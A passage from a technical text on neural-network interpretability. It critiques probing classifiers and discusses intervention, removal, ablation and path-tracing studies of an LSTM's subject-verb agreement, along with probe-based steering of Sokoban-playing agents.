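The edit uses the correct label of every test sentence. With that label, a researcher can always make the model choose the right verb, for instance by adding a large multiple of $u_{is} - u_{are}$ to the second layer's hidden state just before a singular verb. The output formula guarantees that this works, so its success would reveal nothing about how the network tracks number. The rise to 85.4% is also not an improvement that anyone could use on new text, because applying the edit requires already knowing the subject's number.

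The experiment is informative because the edit comes several words before the verb, where no formula guarantees an effect. Let $m$ be the log-odds of the plural verb form and $g$ its gradient with respect to the state at the subject. For a small edit,

$$\Delta m \approx 0.5\,(y - p)\; w \cdot g.$$

The result thus depends on how well the classifier's weights line up with the direction in which a change most affects the verb. The paper does not report three comparisons that would help to interpret this result.

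**A random direction of equal size.** The researcher replaces $w$ with a random vector of the same length, again adding it for plural subjects and subtracting it for singular ones. This would show whether the classifier's direction affects the verb more than an arbitrary one does. In 650 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about ±0.04 with $g$. Passing this control is necessary but not difficult, because classifier weights with a cosine of 0.2 with $g$ would have five times the typical random effect while being 78 degrees away from the most effective direction.

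One control is to repeat the edit with the label reversed, pushing the state towards the wrong number. If the direction controls number, the model should then choose *are* after *The key*. If the edit only helps the LSTM hold on to whatever subject it has read, the verb should not change. This control has far more room to show an effect, because it can flip 32 original sentences that the model gets right, whereas the published edit could repair only nine. The researcher would have to match the sizes of the pushes, because when a classifier gives a singular subject a plural probability of 0.05, the update moves the state by $0.025w$ towards singular but by $0.475w$ towards plural, 19 times as far.

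The researcher changes the state toward the grammatical number to which the classifier assigns the higher probability, rather than toward the correct label, so the change adds no outside information. A rise in accuracy would mean that the state at the subject already held the number and the LSTM did not fully use it. No rise would mean that the published gain came from the supplied labels.

The result supports a modest causal claim. Moving the state at the subject along the classifiers' weights, towards the correct number, changes some verb choices several words later, and it corrects more choices than it makes wrong. This is some evidence that Harding's criterion of use is met. The size of the gain does not measure how much the unedited network relies on the same direction.

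Correcting an error by changing the state at the subject also does not show that the error began there. In the earlier example, where a subject's signal competes with an attractor's pull, the attractor caused all three failures, but adding 1 to the subject's signal would correct two of them.

### Steering a game-playing network

A more recent experiment on a recurrent network includes both a random direction and a push towards a worse choice. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent has three convolutional LSTM layers, whose memory cells have the same layout as the board, with 32 values per square. Before every move, it makes three state updates, which Bush and colleagues call ticks.

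Linear probes were trained to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers are the four directions and "never", for squares where this will not happen again. Each probe sees only the 32 values of one square and has 160 weights. These probes did much better than ones given the raw picture of the board.

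Bush and colleagues then forced the agent to stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over these ticks, and the researchers took this as a sign that the agent refines a plan before it acts. But they had trained the probes only on the last tick of each move, so part of the improvement could come from the states becoming more like the training states. The same difficulty arises in a temporal generalisation matrix. The agent's behaviour provides separate evidence. In puzzles where an obvious first push blocks a corridor, the agent solved at least half with no extra moves when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra moves to solve at least half when it had length 14.

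To test whether the decoded plan affects the agent's moves, the researchers built puzzles with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the cells along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the cell at the start of the long one:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five trained and five random probes and over 200 puzzles of each type:

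| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In five of the six comparisons, the random vectors produced the intended detour in more than a quarter of the puzzles, perhaps because disturbing the cells along the short route is sometimes enough to keep the agent away from it. Their success also varied widely between random probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route. Without this comparison, a success rate of 30% would have looked like evidence for the probe's direction. The trained vectors did much better in every case, although the first layer's advantage for boxes was only 25 points.

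The detour is longer than the agent's normal route, so the edit cannot have worked by generally improving its play. For the LSTM, pushing the state towards the wrong number would rule out the same explanation. The success rates still come from only one agent and from puzzles built for the purpose, with 25 designs of each type, each in eight rotated or reflected versions.

### Removing a property

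Adding a signal shows what the network does when the signal is stronger than usual. A researcher can test whether the network needs the signal it already has by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to the transformer BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. Their procedure does not use the correct label of the sentence it edits.

For a single direction, removal means subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along the classifier's weights:

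$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Afterwards $w \cdot a'$ is zero for every input, so the classifier always gives the same answer. A new classifier may still detect the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection. They trained one classifier after another and removed the directions each had found, until a new one scored at most one percentage point above always giving the most common answer.

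They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their main results as percentages. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94%, because the word it had to predict was visible in its input.

| Property | Most common answer | Classifier | Directions removed | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
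|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that can be decoded but isn't needed for word prediction. A linear classifier found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information from BERT's last layer slightly improved word prediction. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by four. Accuracy fell most for function words. In some sentences, BERT predicted *rotate*, *say* and *final* in place of *and*, *of*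 and *a*.

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a classifier's accuracy on a property and the effect of removing that property, but with only six properties, a fairly strong correlation could go undetected. The procedure also deletes more of the vector for some properties than for others. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting the same number at random did almost as much damage. The researchers therefore avoid ranking the properties by importance.

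The result for phrase boundaries applies to the last layer, just before BERT predicts a word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundary information from earlier layers, some middle layers did matter. An LSTM could show the same pattern across timesteps. The number signal in a component might be essential at the subject but unnecessary after the verb.

Linear removal can also leave the property encoded in another form. When the researchers removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, classifiers on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers evidently made the information linearly readable again. An LSTM could do the same with the number of *key*, since its gates multiply activations at every word. The network might therefore still depend on number even if agreement survived the removal of a direction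 at the subject.

### When removal deletes the wrong feature

A fall in performance is equally hard to interpret, because removing the classifier's direction can also remove features unrelated to the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier may rely on such features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy.

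Agreement provides a natural example. Suppose that an LSTM chooses the verb by the number of the latest noun, held in one unit, and never uses a second unit that holds the subject's number. Positive values mean plural. Suppose also that the second unit happens to be more active in sentences with an attractor:

| Subject | Latest noun | State before removal | State after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
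| plural | plural | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| singular | singular | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| plural | singular | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| singular | plural | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second unit alone would classify the subject correctly in all four rows. But a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples gives both units the same weight, because the latest noun's number moves the examples further from the boundary in the two ordinary cases. Kumar and colleagues analyse classifiers of this type, and logistic regression converges to one on separable data if it is trained for long enough. Removing the shared direction sets both units to zero in ordinary sentences. The network can then only guess the verb, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using the subject's number.

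Kumar and colleagues also tested the problem in practice. They trained text classifiers on data in which an irrelevant property never varied, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it, and then removed that property. A correct procedure would have left their accuracy unchanged. In one test, the classifiers detected contradictions between two sentences, and the property was the presence of words like *nobody* and *never*. Whenever these words were correlated with contradiction in the data used for the removal, accuracy eventually fell to chance. In an artificial task where the property was sentence length, accuracy fell to chance even without a correlation, but more slowly.

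Stopping the procedure earlier did not solve the problem. On the artificial task, with the two labels matching in 80% of examples, the procedure had already made a classifier that ignored sentence length depend on it by the time accuracy began to fall. At that point, changing the length of a sentence altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In another control, they gave BERT the removed property back as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. If removal had deleted only that property, performance should recover. It did for most properties, but it reached only 74% for grammatical relations, which they took as a sign that removal had deleted other information too. Retraining alone added three or four points, so a return to 94% is not quite a full recovery.

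The objection also applies to the 2018 edit. If the classifiers gave weight to features that merely correlate with number, the edit changed those features too, and they may have affected the choice of verb. A random direction would not detect this, since it would leave both number and the correlated features almost unchanged. Sentences with past-tense verbs could help test for it, because *walked* has the same form in the singular and plural. An edit that changed only number should hardly change the probabilities of such verbs.

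### Transplanting states between runs

The size of an edit and the need for a label both disappear if the new value comes from another sentence. To apply this to the LSTM, a researcher would run it on *The key* and on *The keys* and exchange only the part of the two states that lies along the classifier's weights. If $a$ is the state to be edited and $a^*$ the other one, the edited state is

$$a' = a + \frac{w \cdot a^* - w \cdot a}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

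If this direction encodes the number that the LSTM uses, the verb should switch from *is* to *are* in one sentence and from *are* to *is* in the other. Researchers call this exchange an interchange intervention. They compare the network's output after the exchange with the output of a hypothetical algorithm in which the corresponding variable has changed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs match.

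One direction may be too simple to capture the variable. A more general method transforms the whole state with an invertible function $\phi$, exchanges some of the transformed values, and transforms the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every network can be matched perfectly to every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different states and that every possible output is produced by some state. The state then retains all the information in the input, so a flexible enough $\phi$ can itself compute the algorithm's variable, and its inverse can return a state that leads to the required output.

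Their experiments reached this limit in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as *When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to …* with the right name. With a sufficiently powerful $\phi$, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on this task, although they cannot perform it. As the models were trained, the function needed for a perfect match became less complex, which indicates that training does produce a simpler structure.

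Intervening on a network therefore still leaves the problem that a classifier can solve the task by itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex $\phi$ may be without an assumption about how networks encode information. The 2018 edit avoids this difficulty because it only adds a multiple of a fixed vector. But the supplied label causes a related problem, because it too contributes part of the answer from outside the network.

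Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to predict the outcome of a transplant. They studied the transformers LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once directly. The researchers took the state at each token of the written reasoning and put it in place of the last state of the direct prompt. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model then gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not.

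A linear probe predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. Control probes, trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position to measure this effect, reached only 0.55 and 0.53. Unlike *singular*, which describes the sentence, the labels here record a causal effect. Applying the method to the LSTM would mean training a classifier to predict whether transplanting a state changes the verb.

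Mehrafarin and Konstas also used the labels to steer the models. For each question, they averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and turned the last state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy of direct answers rose from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, more than the models achieved with written reasoning. Turning the state towards the average of the failed states lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

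As in 2018, the edit depended on the correct answer, which was used to decide which states counted as recovering. The directions did not work without it. Accuracy stayed at about the level of the direct prompt when the directions were averaged over all questions of a task or predicted from the prompt. On a question with two or four possible answers, some of the roughly 200 states in a chain may lead to the correct one by luck, and the procedure selects those states. A useful control would be to build a direction from the states that lead to one particular wrong answer. If the model then gave that answer just as reliably, the high accuracies would come from how the states were selected and not from knowledge of the solution.

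The researchers deliberately did not steer along their probes' weights. A probe's weights separate the classes, but they need not point from the average of one class to the average of the other, because some of them may only cancel noise. In these models, the weights had a median cosine of 0.30 (LLaMA) and 0.23 (Qwen) with a vector that almost coincided with the difference between the averages. The 2018 edit moved the state along the classifier's weights. In the earlier example of a cell with values $(y + n, n)$, the best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, so an edit along its weights would change the second unit, which contains only noise, as much as the first. Moving the LSTM's state along the difference between its average singular and plural states would avoid this.

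## Removing units and tracing paths through the gates

The 2018 edits relied on directions that a classifier had found. Three later studies examined the same LSTM in other ways. One removed single units, another split each prediction into contributions from earlier words, and the third traced the subject's influence through the network's equations. Their results can be used to check what Giulianelli and colleagues inferred from their classifiers.

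All three studies use template sentences that Lakretz and colleagues generated. The seven templates range from *The boy greets* to *The boy near the car kindly greets*, with 600 sentences for every combination of singular and plural nouns.

### Ablating units one at a time

Lakretz and colleagues set one unit's activation to zero, repeated the agreement tests, and did this for each of the LSTM's 1,300 units. If many units share the number information, no single ablation should matter much. But two units in the second layer had an exceptional effect. Removing unit 988 harmed agreement only with singular subjects, and removing unit 776 only with plural ones, so the researchers called them the singular and the plural unit. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with a dash where the loss was below 10%:

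| Sentences | Intact | Without singular unit | Without plural unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The boy near the car greets* | 99.2 | – | – |
| *The boy near the cars greets* | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| *The boys near the car greet* | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| *The boys near the cars greet* | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |
| *The boys near Pat greet* | 68.9 | – | 39.9 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | – | 75.3 |

Removing either unit had no substantial effect when the verb followed the subject directly, or after one adverb or a pair like *most probably*. When *and* joined two adverbs, as in *The boy openly and deliberately greets*, removing the singular unit lowered accuracy on singular subjects from 98.7% to 82%, and removing the plural unit lowered accuracy on plural subjects from 99.3% to 79.2%. The main results also held for LSTMs trained with other random starting weights and settings.

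Removing the plural unit lowers accuracy even when both nouns are plural, whereas removing the singular unit has no substantial effect when both are singular. On the Wikipedia sentences, only removing the plural unit had a clear effect, a loss of 18.6 points. If about 32% of the subjects are plural and the whole loss falls on these, accuracy on plural subjects dropped by about 58 points, to well below chance. This would mean that the LSTM mostly predicts singular verbs without its plural unit, instead of guessing.

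### How the gates protect the stored number

Plots of the two units' average activations show how they store number in sentences with a prepositional phrase:

| Timestep | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | shut, so the old value disappears | open for the unit's own number, shut for the other | no clear role |
| Between subject and verb | open, so the stored value stays | nearly shut, so the second noun cannot enter | no clear role |
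| Last word before the verb | open | nearly shut | at its maximum, so the value reaches the output layer |

The input gate is still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as *car door*, where the second noun determines the number.

After a singular subject, the singular unit's cell is strongly negative. Its output weights for singular verb forms are also negative, so the product raises the score of *greets*. After a plural subject, the forget gate clears the cell and the input gate stays shut, which should leave the cell near zero. Setting the unit to zero therefore puts it in roughly the state a plural subject would produce, which would explain why ablating it hardly affects plural sentences.

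### Two uses for a classifier

Ablating one unit at a time cannot detect information that several units share, because the remaining units can make up for the missing one. Testing every pair of units would take 844,350 runs, and testing larger groups would take far more. Lakretz and colleagues therefore used classifiers to address two questions.

The first question was whether units other than the two long-distance ones carry number. They tested this with the classifier trained at the subject, whose predictions reversed at the second noun. They also identified ten short-distance units in the second layer. At the subject, each unit alone predicted the subject's number with an AUC above 0.9, but the AUC fell to zero once another noun of the opposite number appeared. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the easier templates significantly more than ablating random groups of the same size.

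The researchers next asked what controls the gates of the long-distance units. They trained a linear regression to predict syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word, from the hidden states of all units. Because depth tends to increase with position in the sentence, they sampled positions and depths evenly. The regression explained 85% of the variance, and a small group of units had unusually large weights. Correlated units can make such weights misleading, so the researchers also ablated the group. This reduced accuracy significantly more than ablating random groups (1,000 were sampled) in four of five tests with an intervening noun, and the difference narrowly missed significance in the fifth.

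Only one unit in the group, unit 1150, had an easily interpretable pattern. Its activity rises from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. This looks more like a marker for an unfinished subject-verb dependency than a measure of depth, so the classifier helped to find the unit, but its label did not describe what the unit does.

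The learned weights connect unit 1150 to the long-distance units. Its contribution to the singular unit's forget gate, before the sigmoid, is

$$V^{f}_{988,1150}\; h^{1150}_{t-1}.$$

Unit 1150's weight to the forget gate is positive, and its activity is positive between subject and verb, so it pushes the gate towards 1. Its weight to the input gate is negative, so it pushes that gate towards 0. After scaling for the activity of the sending units, the weights to the two forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and those to the two input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. When unit 1150's activity turns negative at the end of the dependency, the effect reverses and the cells can take in new content.

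The first round of ablations included unit 1150, but only ablating the singular and plural units consistently reduced accuracy to around chance in the hardest sentences. Other inputs therefore probably help maintain the gate values of those units when unit 1150 is missing.

### Splitting a prediction into contributions

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, asked how much each earlier word contributes to the score of a verb form. They adapted contextual decomposition, a method that splits every state into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen word and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. With $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, the score of a verb form $w$ becomes

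$$u_w \cdot h_t + d_w = u_w \cdot \beta_t + u_w \cdot \gamma_t + d_w,$$

so $u_w \cdot \beta_t$ is the chosen word's contribution. The difficulty lies in carrying the split through the LSTM's non-linear functions. For the hyperbolic tangent of a sum, the method averages over the two orders in which the parts could be added:

$$S(\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta + \gamma) - \tanh(\gamma) + \tanh(\beta)\big].$$

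When a forget gate multiplies a cell, one of the resulting terms combines the subject's part of the cell with the part of the gate that comes from other words. The original method gave the subject no credit for this term. That would leave out most of what the long-distance units do, since they store the subject's number in cells whose gates unit 1150 helps to control. Jumelet and colleagues therefore assigned the term to the subject. Their version credits the word that supplied the cell's content, and a word that only keeps a gate open gets no credit for what the gate preserves.

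They then let the LSTM choose the verb from one part of the information at a time. "Constants" in the table means the fixed terms $b$ in the LSTM's equations, together with its starting state. Accuracies are again in per cent:

| Subject and second noun | All information | Subject only | Constants only | Subject without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, none | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
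| plural, none | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, name | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

With the constants alone, the LSTM nearly always chooses a singular verb. Its choice of a plural verb depends on evidence from a plural noun, while singular verbs also get support from elsewhere. Jumelet and colleagues concluded that singular is the LSTM's default. Frequency does not explain this, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text. Hupkes suggests that this default may be why removing the plural unit does more damage than removing the singular one.

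The size of the effect depends on the approximation. The original method always added the constants first, which inflates their share. If the word's part, the rest and the constant are all 0.4, averaging over every order gives each of them 0.28. Adding the constant first gives it 0.38 and leaves 0.23 for each of the others. When the constants were removed, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor was 14.3% with the original order and 60.5% with averaging. The preference for singular appeared with both methods.

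### Reading a default with a two-way classifier

A classifier whose only outputs are "singular" and "plural" cannot distinguish a singular signal from the absence of a plural one. Suppose a unit is 1 after a plural subject and 0 otherwise, including before any noun appears. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 would classify every subject correctly, although the unit contains no positive signal for singular. At the opening *The*, the classifier would always output "singular", which is correct in 68% of the Wikipedia sentences.

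If the unit's plural value then faded to 0.4, the classifier would label every sentence singular. Its accuracy on a balanced test set would be 50%, as if the number information had disappeared, but its AUC would still be 1. Measuring accuracy separately for singular and plural subjects would reveal the problem. A researcher could also apply the classifier to the LSTM's starting state, where a confident "singular" prediction would suggest that the classifier treats missing evidence as singular.

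The real LSTM also has a singular unit, so its code is not entirely one-sided. The default may be enough when no plural noun competes with the subject, and the singular unit may be needed when one does. This would fit most of the ablation results, but not the result for *The boy openly and deliberately greets*, where removing the singular unit lowered accuracy although there is no competing noun.

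The output layer's bias terms also complicate the comparison, because they favour plural verbs. In Hupkes's results, removing them raised accuracy from 87.2% to 94.3% for singular subjects with a plural attractor, and lowered it from 92.0% to 83.0% for plural subjects with a singular attractor. The threshold at which the LSTM switches from *greets* to *greet* therefore depends on values outside the hidden state. A classifier that finds the right direction may still set a different threshold and disagree with the LSTM on borderline sentences.

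### Influence along paths

In the third study, *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) measured how a change in the subject's number travels to the verb. They defined the outcome $q$ as the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and represented a number-neutral subject by $x^0$, the midpoint between the singular and plural word vectors. They averaged the gradient of $q$ along the line from $x^0$ to the actual vector $x$, then multiplied each entry by the matching entry of $x - x^0$. These products sum to exactly the change in $q$ between the neutral and the actual subject.

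The chain rule divides this gradient among all the routes through the LSTM. A path's share is the product of the derivatives along its steps, averaged in the same way:

$$\chi_{\text{path}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{(n_1 \to n_2)\,\in\,\text{path}} \frac{\partial n_2}{\partial n_1}\Big].$$

One path consistently carried more positive influence than any other. It runs from the subject's word vector through the first layer's candidate, memory cell and hidden state, into the second layer's candidate, and then along the second layer's memory cell until the hidden state just before the verb. With singular subjects, this path carried 47% of the positive influence when the verb immediately followed the subject. When a prepositional phrase separated them, there were 6,946 possible paths, and the main one carried 10% for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. That is far more than a typical path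 carries, but most of the influence still travels by other paths.

The main path contains no gates but still depends on them, because the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ along the direct route between memory cells is $f_t$. Over several words, the forget gate at each step therefore multiplies the influence, whether or not its value contains information about number. The influence along paths that go through a gate instead reflects how far the subject's number changes the gate's value.

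To test the main path, Lu and colleagues replaced selected activations with their averages over all sentences. When only the candidates at the subject kept their real values, every gate had the same value whatever the subject's number. The table gives accuracies in per cent for sentences with a prepositional phrase:

| Subject and second noun | Baseline | Only the subject's candidates kept | Subject's candidates averaged | Second noun's candidates averaged |
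|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 95 | 71 | 77 | 95 |
| singular, plural | 74 | 75 | 36 | 94 |
| plural, singular | 80 | 69 | 24 | 92 |
| plural, plural | 97 | 68 | 66 | 91 |

Keeping only the subject's candidates preserves about half of the baseline's advantage over guessing. Averaging them leaves overall accuracy at 51%, but this figure doesn't show that the verb now tends to agree with the second noun. The baseline accuracy is lower than the accuracies Lakretz and colleagues report for the same LSTM and sentences. Lu and colleagues call the baseline the uncompressed model but define it by the activations between subject and verb, which may account for the difference.

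### Ablation against influence

Lu and colleagues divided the main path by unit and found the same two units that ablation had found, but they disagreed with the earlier interpretation of what the units do. In their analysis, both units are influential for singular and plural subjects, and also when the verb immediately follows the subject.

The disagreement over number may come from the two reference points. Suppose that the singular unit holds −1 after a singular subject, 0 after a plural one and −0.5 after a neutral one. The unit differs from its neutral value by 0.5 after both singular and plural subjects, so it has influence in both cases. Ablation sets the unit to 0, which is already its value after a plural subject, so it finds no effect there. Lu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that zero may not be the network's neutral state.

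Redundancy could explain the disagreement over distance. If the two long-distance units contribute 3 to the difference between the verb scores and other units contribute 2, the long-distance units have the most influence, but removing them still leaves a difference of 2, so the LSTM still chooses the right verb. But Lu and colleagues also call the two long-distance units the only important ones for short-distance agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of accuracy when Lakretz and colleagues ablated the ten short-distance units.

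Lu and colleagues claim that their method gives a finer and more complete account than classifiers or ablation can. Paths show when and in which direction information moves, which a classifier's accuracy cannot show. Tracing them also doesn't require assuming in advance that a component represents grammatical number. But the method does assume that the difference between two word vectors captures whether a noun is singular or plural, and the number of paths grows exponentially with sentence length. The paper also describes ablation as association-based, although ablation involves changing the network's activations and observing the result.

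### Checking the classifiers' account

Hupkes regards the unit study as confirmation of the two mechanisms in the 2018 study, and the long-distance units fit the stable "deep" encoding. The short-distance units fit the "surface" encoding less well, because neither group of units replaces the other. The long-distance units store the number as soon as the subject appears, and the short-distance units keep tracking each new noun. This explains why a classifier trained at the subject might fail after the attractor, but not why it transferred poorly to the words before the attractor.

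The template sentences give little support to the claim that number is often corrupted at the subject. When Jumelet and colleagues kept only the subject's contribution, the LSTM chose the right verb for at least 98% of plural subjects. When Lu and colleagues averaged the attractor's candidates and left the subject's processing unchanged, accuracy rose to at least 92%. If the state had held the wrong number from the start, this change would not have corrected so many verbs. However, the subjects here are simple nouns like *boy*, and the LSTM may fail on Wikipedia sentences for other reasons.

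A gate's classifier score is a poor guide to its causal importance. The three gates of the second layer scored almost the same, between 0.86 and 0.87, but they have different functions in the long-distance units. At the subject, the input gate differs by number and determines what the unit stores. Between subject and verb, the forget gate is essential because it stays open for both singular and plural, so a classifier can detect little from it. The averaging test supports this distinction, since the LSTM did better than chance even when no gate contained information about number. None of the three studies ranks whole gates by their causal effect, so there is still no direct comparison with the 2018 ranking. To make one, one could average the forget, input and output gates separately at each timestep and measure the loss of accuracy.

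### Dissecting a network that plans

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes as still among the most widely used tools for explaining how networks compute. But a probe can detect a feature without revealing the computation that uses it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Work on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle on which Bush and colleagues tested their probes, shows what dissecting a network can add to probing it.

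Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a convolutional recurrent network trained to play the game. They found that particular channels of its hidden state, each with one value per square of the board, store future moves. A high value on a square means a box there will be pushed in the channel's direction. This agrees with what Bush and colleagues had decoded from their agent using probes.

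The weights between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend planned routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goal. At an obstacle, the network places negative values in the channels. The same weights carry these values back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form. Probes had shown that the decoded plan improved over successive updates, but their accuracy could not have distinguished this backtracking from other ways of improving a plan.
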